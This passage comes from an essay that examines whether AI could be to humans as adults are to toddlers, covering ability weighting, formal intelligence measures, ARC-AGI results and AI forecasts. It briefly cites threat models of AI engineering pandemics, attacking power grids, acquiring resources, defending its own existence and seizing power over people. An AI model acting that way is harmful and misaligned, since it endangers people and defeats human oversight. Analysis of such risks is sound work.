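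Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the objection. They call a mind's intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours, and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any human would make. Both can occur within a single field. For example, image-recognition programs that label ordinary photographs well can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think such mistakes prove that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans are. For the same reason, they don't think a high IQ score proves much about an AI's other abilities.

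They expect AI to keep some weaknesses as long as its design differs from ours, so they doubt that it will ever outperform people at virtually everything. They also consider a formula that gives a low total to any system with a serious weakness, but they would call its result arbitrary too. Fourati had proposed a very similar formula a few months earlier.

Strange intelligence makes the toddler a misleading model even if AI gets far ahead of us. Toddlers are behind adults in ways that adults understand, because every adult was once a toddler. Someone who pictures AI as the adult might expect it to have an adult's common sense and then, after seeing it make a silly mistake, wrongly conclude that it can't be dangerous. An AI could lack some abilities that people have and still have power over those people.

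### An example with three abilities

Suppose we score an adult, a toddler and an AI on three abilities:

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Toddler | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| AI | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The adult is better than the toddler at all three, so the adult comes out ahead under any weights. The AI is slightly better than the adult at the first two abilities and much worse at the third, where even the toddler beats it. Give the third ability a weight of w and let the other two share the rest. The totals are then

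adult = 90,

toddler = 10(1 − w) + 30w = 10 + 20w,

AI = 100(1 − w) + 20w = 100 − 80w.

The AI beats the adult only if 100 − 80w is more than 90, which means w has to be less than 0.125. With equal weights, w is a third and the AI scores about 73. So whether this AI is "smarter than humans" depends on whether the third ability counts for less than an eighth of intelligence, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle that.

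The threshold also depends on how we score the third test. If we stretched the lower end of its scale so that the AI got 60 and the toddler 65, the order would stay the same, but the AI would beat the adult whenever w was less than 0.25.

On the original scores, the toddler comparison is false whatever the weights, because the AI can lead the adult by at most 10 points, while the adult leads the toddler by at least 60. This is partly because the scores stop at 100. Without that cap, if the AI scored 300 on each of the first two abilities, its average with equal weights would be 207, compared with 90 for the adult and 17 for the toddler. The AI would then lead the adult by 117 points and the adult would lead the toddler by 73, so the toddler comparison would be true even though the AI was still worse than the toddler at the third ability.

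Any total of this kind assumes that being extremely good at one thing can make up for being bad at another, which is only sometimes true. If the third ability is recognising smells, an AI seeking power would hardly need it, but if the third ability is planning, being three times as good as an adult at the other two might not help much.

### Replies to the objection

In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than Felten because they are better at every one of these skills. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension. Felten also notes that an AI doesn't have to be humanlike or have unlimited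 intelligence to outperform us, so superintelligence could exist even if Kelly is right on both points.

The reply refutes the claim that "smarter" is meaningless, but it doesn't cover an AI that is ahead in some dimensions and behind in others. Felten accepts that current machines are like this. He expects them to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, so there may be no single day on which AI becomes smarter than people. A commenter on his post adds that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them fairly objectively, but we don't have as good a list for intelligence.

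Under Bostrom's looser definition, a superintelligence only has to be far ahead in "virtually all domains of interest". The AI in the example doesn't qualify, since it is ahead in only two domains out of three. But if we divided each of its two strong abilities into 50 narrower ones, the same AI would be ahead in 100 domains out of 101. Counting domains is therefore as arbitrary as weighting them unless we have a reason to choose a particular list. We can use the words "of interest" to choose one if we say what we are interested in.

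A warning like Hinton's depends on the abilities an AI would need to get its way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer a pandemic, another carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, and a third acquire resources and defend its own existence. None of them would need to score 100%. This is a strong reply to Kelly, but it also makes the toddler comparison less useful. If the danger comes from a few abilities, we can ask how good AI is at those without first deciding how intelligent it is overall.

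An AI's weaknesses could still protect people if a harmful plan depended on the abilities it lacked. An AI that forgot everything between conversations would struggle to carry out a year-long plot, though it could keep notes, as forgetful people do. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Examples include putting a huge amount of text in front of a model because it can't remember what it read last week, and letting it search for facts that it would otherwise get wrong. The researchers consider these workarounds brittle and expensive, and they may be right. But a score of zero for storing memories doesn't measure how much an AI could do with good notes.

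The physical world may be a more reliable obstacle. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem. He argues that no mind could work out how to stop ageing just by reading the existing research, because the answer requires new experiments, which can go no faster than the cells being studied. The need for slow experiments limits how much power an AI could get from intelligence alone, especially in biology, but less so in hacking or persuasion, where an AI can try something and see the result within minutes.

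### Are the weak spots closing?

An old saying in AI is that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. Models could do calculus before they could reliably count the objects in a picture. If such weaknesses disappear, the disagreement over how to weight abilities will matter less, because an AI that is better than humans at every ability scores higher under any weights.

Adam Khoja, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, and the journalist Laura Hiscott went through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that GPT-4o got 43.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE in 2024, and GPT-5 got 70.8% in 2025. People average 88.9%, so the gap shrank from 45 points to 18 in a little over a year. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of its position in a space, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average.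 Progress was slower on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and the best models did only slightly better than guessing.

Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures of visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged the grids in the original ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but the models did much worse. If poor visual perception explains several low scores, improving it could raise them all.

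Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix almost every weakness on the list. The exception is storing long-term memories, which they think needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Those models' progress is hard to check because the official website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

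The ARC puzzles provide more recent evidence, which shows both rapid progress and a large remaining gap. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 18% to 85% in roughly half a year. But its successor, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 with 135 unfamiliar environments that work like small video games. GPT-5.5, which had done well on the earlier puzzles, scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. The blogger ddxgz, who reported these results in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, had expected low scores but not such low ones. Companies have released stronger models since then, so these figures may be out of date.

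Neither result is a fair sample of what AI can do. People who design a test like ARC-AGI-3 look for tasks that current models fail, so new tests will keep producing very low scores as long as anyone can find such tasks. Developers work on the weaknesses that well-known tests reveal, so models can improve faster on those than on others. It would be more informative to know whether it is getting harder to find tasks that ordinary people do easily and the best models can't do at all. The jump on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that models can overcome individual weaknesses quickly, but ARC-AGI-3 suggests that big ones still remained to be found in spring 2026.

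### How tests of machine cognition mislead

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks most AI researchers lack training in the kind of experiments psychologists run on babies and animals. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she illustrates the problem with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been using tiny, unintended changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

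Mitchell gives a similar case from AI. One system answered questions about scientific diagrams well, even when researchers removed the diagrams. Something in the wording of the questions revealed the answers. Without this check, the test would have seemed to show that the system could read diagrams.

Tests on human infants can also go wrong, as Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A second shape helped it up and a third pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies' preference changed accordingly.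 A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. The toddler comparison assumes that we know what small children can do, but even this has taken psychologists years to work out.

Mitchell recommends six habits for anyone testing AI:

1. Watch for the tendency to see human qualities in anything that talks fluently.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments.
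3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability carries over.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance (what a system does on a test) from competence (what it is able to do).
6. Study the failures, and publish them.

Her group used the third when others reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies. In one problem, the solver must change "pqrs" in the same way that "abc" changes to "abd". The group made new versions with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse.

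In another experiment, Mitchell's group gave simpler ARC-style puzzles to people and to three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When their grids were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models stated either a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but wasn't the intended one. Scoring only the grids would therefore have made the models look more humanlike than they were.

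Reynolds proposes a related check for the AGI score, which is to retest the model the next day on similar problems, without access to the earlier conversation. If its reasoning score falls from 70% to 30%, the first score measured something temporary.

Most of Mitchell's examples are tests that overstate AI's competence, but poor performance can also hide competence. A model that fails a puzzle because the grid is too big may still be able to do the reasoning. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) describes ten tasks modelled on a children's intelligence test, which AI agents complete by operating a web browser. An agent that is clumsy with a browser could get a low score for processing speed even if it thinks quickly.

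She also warns against describing AI's abilities as a list of tasks, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the "tyranny of tasks". AI systems can beat doctors on tests of reading medical images, yet there is still a shortage of radiologists, because the job is more than a series of well-defined tasks. The AGI score is also a list of tasks, so an AI could get full marks on all ten abilities and still be bad at combining them over several months in a changing situation, as running a company or seizing power would require.

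Whether an AI gets the right answer for the right reason matters a great deal for predicting what else it can do. If it has learned a shortcut, its success on one test is little evidence of how it will do on the next. The reason matters less once the AI has succeeded at the thing people were worried about, because it has still done that thing, even if it doesn't understand how.

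## Formal definitions that give every agent a score

Anyone who scores AI on a list of human abilities has to choose the list. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this choice by including every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this definition into a formula that scores any possible agent, from one that acts at random to a superintelligence.

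### Legg and Hutter's formula

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. If the coins are fair, the best agent always guesses 1 and is right half the time. With some imagination, almost any game or problem can be described as this kind of exchange.

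The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action after any possible history.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
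- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but it gives 58 next. An intelligent agent should bet on 10, and the weights are meant to give higher scores to agents that make such bets.

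*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify how much weight each environment gets. Using it this way does seem a stretch, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe. It isn't obvious that chess should count for less than noughts and crosses because its rules take longer to describe.

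Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general way to calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. *Universal Intelligence* suggests approximating the score by testing agents in a random sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Being unable to compute the score wouldn't make the toddler comparison meaningless, just as the distance to a star was a definite number before anyone could measure it.

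### A toy version with two machines

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that defines what counts as a program. Suppose there are only three environments, each with two buttons. "Repeat" rewards the agent for pressing the same button as last time, and "Alternate" rewards it for switching. "Primes" rewards it for pressing the left button on prime-numbered turns and the right button on all others.

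On machine 1, the shortest programs for these games are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. (Real ones would be longer.) Machine 2 has a built-in instruction for prime numbers, so "Primes" has the shortest program and "Repeat" the longest. Two agents earn these rewards:

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Alternate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
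| Primes | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On machine 1, the scores are

A = 0.8/2 + 0.6/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.575,

B = 0.4/2 + 0.6/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.45.

On machine 2, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.6. A is more intelligent than B on machine 1 but less intelligent on machine 2, even though neither agent's behavior changes.

Complexity depends much less on the machine. Any reference machine can run another's programs if it has a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. A few hundred extra bits hardly affect the complexity of a long book, but they matter a great deal here because the weights are powers of two. A 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy version, no program changes by more than 2 bits.

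### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter himself helped to show how serious this problem is. He had earlier defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence, as long as it and the test use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that almost anything can happen if the machines differ:

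- An AIXI built on the wrong machine can score as close as we like to the lowest possible score.
- If we keep AIXI as it is and change the machine behind the test, AIXI's score can be as close as we like to 0 while other agents score nearly 1.
- Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can come as close as we like to the top score on some machine.

The proof of the last result uses a machine rigged to give most of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent acts like one chosen agent, such as the one that does nothing. At the first departure, all rewards stop permanently. Almost any other behaviour therefore scores very badly, and copying the chosen agent is close to the best strategy, even if that means doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

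They also proved that no agent dominates any other if we include every computable environment. Dominance would have settled a ranking whatever the weights. For any toddler, there is a game that gives rewards forever if the player's first move is the one that this toddler would make, and gives none otherwise. An adult who would start differently does worse than the toddler in that game. Like the "no free lunch" theorems, this result is a reason to compare minds only in environments that we care about, and it doesn't mean that toddlers and adults are equally intelligent. But we would then have to choose those environments, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

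### Are some machines more natural?

Defenders of the definition can reply that nobody would choose a rigged machine. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, and suggested allowing only very simple machines. They found that the ranking of the simple agents they considered didn't depend much on which natural machine was chosen, and expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. An agent that does well in nearly every environment will score highly under most weightings.

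It is harder to define "natural" precisely. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation he needed has no solution. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between a candidate machine and a standard one, but point out that we would then have to choose the standard one. This requirement might not exclude all the rigged machines. A machine rigged to give an agent that does nothing a score within about a thousandth of the top can run the original machine's programs with a translator of about 10 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured agent, but an agent that does nothing can be described very briefly.

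Naturalness seems a good enough answer to the charge that any agent could come out on top. The toddler comparison requires more, because the sizes of the gaps have to survive a change of machine as well as the order. Here are invented rewards for a toddler, an adult and an AI in the same three games:

| | Repeat | Alternate | Primes | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
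| Toddler | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Adult | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7125 |

The AI beats the adult at every game, and the adult never does worse than the toddler, so the three rank in the same order on both machines. On machine 1, the adult leads the toddler by 0.4 and the AI leads the adult by 0.25, so the toddler comparison is false. On machine 2, the adult leads the toddler by 0.175 and the AI leads the adult by about 0.51, so the comparison is true.

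### What a difference in scores would mean

Once we fix the machine, a difference in Υ has a clear meaning, unlike a difference in IQ between a three-year-old and an adult. If one agent scores 0.1 more than another, it earns 0.1 more of the available reward, averaged over all environments with the chosen weights, so expected reward is on an interval scale. But equal steps in reward aren't always equal steps in intelligence, as an example from Leike and Hutter shows. On one machine, a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action decides whether it gets full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so two agents that differ only in their first action can be at opposite ends of the scale. Universal intelligence also has a maximum, like the AGI score, which limits how far above an adult any AI can score.

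An average also hides where an agent fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, by how success changes as tasks get harder. This would tell us more than a single average, but they still have to specify how often each task comes up and how hard it is, which is much the same problem as choosing the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

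In principle, people can have a score, since *Universal Intelligence* allows the agent to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. But it suggests that humans might not score especially well compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing information from our senses.

The weights make this worse. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Most of what makes adults more capable than toddlers, such as talking, cooking and handling money, also happens in complex environments, so the difference between their scores would come mainly from very simple button-pressing games.

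A toddler might not try to win these games. A child who keeps pressing the wrong button because it makes a parent laugh would get a low score, but not from a lack of ability. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since an agent that can find the best action can also find the worst. The formula also includes rewards that arrive arbitrarily late, so a toddler's score could depend on what they do as an adult.

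### Chollet's definition

*Universal Intelligence* says that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how much time they get. In one of its examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns as it explores and then earns 1 per turn. Children are more like the second agent, which is behind by 90 to 36 after 100 turns but ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

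The AI researcher François Chollet made learning the whole of his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Skill is only the output of this process. Leaving out some details, his formula averages the following over a range of tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

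Priors are what is built into the system before it starts a task, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two students with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. A program that stores the right move for every position would get almost no credit, however well it played.

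This partly fits how people talk about intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for being a "walking encyclopedia". A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. The doubt seems right, because a great physicist isn't less intelligent for having needed forty years of slow work to become one.

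Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty with the same mathematics of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either. Legg and Hutter try to cover every possible task, but Chollet thinks any measure needs a particular scope. He thinks a test of general AI should use humans as the benchmark and assume only knowledge that humans share.

### The ARC-AGI tests in late 2026

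Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical test of this idea. They use basic concepts such as objects and counting, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games, and players have to discover both the controls and the goal. GPT-5.5 scored below 1% in the spring, but by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

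The game scores depend heavily on how testers connect the model to the games. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes that it writes for itself. In another, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI reported that using these two features had tripled GPT-5.6's score, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The gap was still large for the models in the December results that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

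| Model | Standard set-up | Best score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher scores are probably a better guide to what the models can do, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move, while the standard scores are better for judging how well a model performs with only its own notes.

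ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition than most tests do, because it counts how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The baseline used to be the second-best player's number, so one lucky run could set it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the change. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

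The model cost much more than human players. Its best run cost about $18,800, which would be about $139 per environment even if it had covered all 135, while a human player cost about $18 per completed game. Cheaper systems are catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored about 76% using a single graphics processor and no internet connection. It learned each game by testing guesses and writing the confirmed rules in files, without changing the underlying network. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the contest for low-cost systems was 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and 91% in 2026.

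ARC Prize doesn't describe GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also warns that ARC-AGI may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. Counting actions measures a player's experience of the new game but not how much training the player had before starting, so it captures only part of Chollet's formula.

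### How much language children and models need

For language, we can estimate that earlier experience. The BabyLM project, a research competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Its organisers estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, so they set the limit at 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 750,000 times the 15 million words a three-year-old might have heard.

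A rough calculation with vocabulary shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose the three-year-old can say 1,000 words and the model can use 100,000:

| | Three-year-old | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard or read | 15 million | 11 trillion |
| Words known | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Words known per million heard or read | 67 | 0.009 |

The model's vocabulary is 100 times as large as the child's, so the model is far ahead on performance. But the child has learned about 7,000 times as many words for each million words of input, which makes the child far more efficient by this measure.

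The second comparison is unfair to the model, because it must have learned most of its vocabulary early in training and used the rest of the text to learn other things. BabyLM avoids this by training models on a child-sized amount of text. In the first round, the best entry did about as well on a test of English grammar as Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens. So models can learn grammar from far less text than companies use. However, the entrants could train on the same text many times, and a three-year-old can do much more with language than a grammar test measures.

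Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. If we count all of it as experience, the child's advantage could disappear. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without it. Evolution also gives children a head start, which Chollet would count among their priors. But the human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, and 11 trillion words take up tens of thousands of times as much space.

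A bigger problem for the toddler comparison is that Chollet's definition might make the gap between toddlers and adults very small. Adults usually learn a new card game faster than three-year-olds, but largely because they already know other games, and his formula adjusts for that experience. In the experiment with blocks and a machine, young children even learned an unlikely rule better than adults did. If adults are only slightly more efficient learners than toddlers, an AI would need only a slight lead over adults to make the comparison true, and if adults are less efficient than toddlers, even an AI somewhat less efficient than adults could make it true.

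An AI's power over people would depend more directly on its skills than on how efficiently it acquired them. An AI that can hack into a bank can steal its money even if it had to read trillions of words to learn how. Efficiency matters more once people start to resist, because the AI then faces situations that weren't in its training. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model can need an enormous amount of training data and still work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

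## Forecasts that use human differences as units of AI progress

Several forecasters have used differences between people as units of future AI progress, such as the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student, or between a typical professional and the best one. They do this because most readers can't tell from a phrase like "a thousand times more computing power" what a model will be able to do.

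### The school ladder

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, put the company's GPT-2 (2019) at roughly the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) at that of an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) at that of a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which he thought could produce models "as smart as PhDs or experts" and able to do the work of an AI researcher.

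Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on growth in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power adds one order of magnitude, just as ten times as much hardware would. He estimates that hardware and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. GPT-4's release and the end of 2027 are nearly five years apart, so the increase over that period would approach his figure of 100,000. He thinks an increase of that size took models from preschooler to high-school student, so another should produce a similar jump.

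The weak step is converting orders of magnitude into school stages. Aschenbrenner bases the stages on abilities that impressed people in each model and would have been impressive in a child of that age. GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can do, but it could barely count to five. He concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". He also thinks that most of GPT-4's remaining failures came from obvious handicaps, such as a lack of tools, and that the "raw intelligence" was mostly there. Training models to reason at length later improved them a great deal, which supports his view somewhat. But this explanation makes the labels hard to test, because he can credit any success to intelligence and blame any failure on a handicap.

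The size of the second jump also depends on how we measure the first. Measured in years, the jump from a four-year-old to a 17-year-old is 13, and another 13 years leads to a 30-year-old, who might have a PhD and a research job, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast. On the W scale of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests, the average person scores about 466 at age four and 514 at 17, and gains only about five more points after that. Another 48 points would put an AI at 562, well above the highest score in the test's norm sample, which was 540.

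### Criticism of the ladder and progress since 2024

Kannegieter (2024), in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected to the ladder's starting point. He argued that if GPT-4 were as smart as a high-school student, it should be able to do many of the jobs such students do. It couldn't drive or reliably multiply long numbers. It could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most students can't, but models also invented court cases and recommended putting glue on pizza. He concluded that showing human and AI growth "on the same axis" hides these differences.

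He also argued that language models can't reason, citing the original ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. Models have since scored nearly full marks on a harder version and solved almost all of FrontierMath, and Claude has helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kannegieter contrasted Aschenbrenner's dates with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060. That date now looks much less accurate than 2027.

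Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, but AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this speedup at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

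Models still do worse on parts of research that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that can help to prove a famous conjecture but can't design a useful test doesn't match any particular stage of human education. Kannegieter may be right that the ladder is a poor description of AI's progress even if Aschenbrenner is right about when AI can do a researcher's job.

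### Superintelligence as twice a human gap

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to define superintelligence as a multiple of the gap between the best and the median human professional. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) defines a superintelligence as "2x better at every cognitive task relative to the best human professional" than that professional is relative to the median one. The December version, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), requires its lead over the best humans to be "2x greater" than their lead over the median professional, but only for "virtually all" cognitive tasks, which brings the definition closer to Bostrom's.

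Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the unit when they define a superintelligent AI researcher, an earlier milestone that covers only AI research. They measure skill by roughly the value of a researcher's labour, and compare gaps by counting doublings. Suppose the best researcher at a company is worth eight median ones. That is three doublings, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Twice the gap is six doublings, so the AI is worth

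8 × 2⁶ = 512 median researchers.

They also describe the AI's lead over the top researcher as "2 doublings more" than that researcher's own lead over the median. The researcher's lead is three doublings, so this could mean that the AI's lead is five, which would make it worth 8 × 2⁵ = 256 median researchers. But they add in brackets that the difference is twice as large "in log space", so they probably mean six doublings, or 512 median researchers. Doubling the gap in ordinary units would give only 22, because the best researcher is worth seven more than the median and the AI would be worth 14 more than the best.

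If the best researcher is worth r median ones, the three results are r³, 4r² and 3r − 2:

| Value of the best researcher | Twice as many doublings | Two more doublings | Twice the gap in ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 10 |
| 8 | 512 | 256 | 22 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 46 |

The first two readings agree only when the best researcher is worth exactly four median ones. The first reading's threshold is also very sensitive to human data. If the best researcher turns out to be worth 16 median ones instead of eight, the value the AI needs to qualify rises eightfold.

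We can roughly compare this definition with the toddler comparison on the W scale, which is also logarithmic. An average adult peaks at about 518, 22 points below the best person in the norm sample, who scored 540. An AI that led the best person by twice as much, or 44 points, would score 584. That is 66 points above the average adult, slightly more than the 61 points between that adult and a three-year-old. So on this scale, a superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it would be about as far above the average adult as Hinton suggests. A larger sample would probably include someone who scored above 540, which would raise the threshold.

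In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues concentrate on milestones that require ranking AI against people but not measuring the gap between them. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters now expect the first in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028.

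### Nine standard deviations above the median

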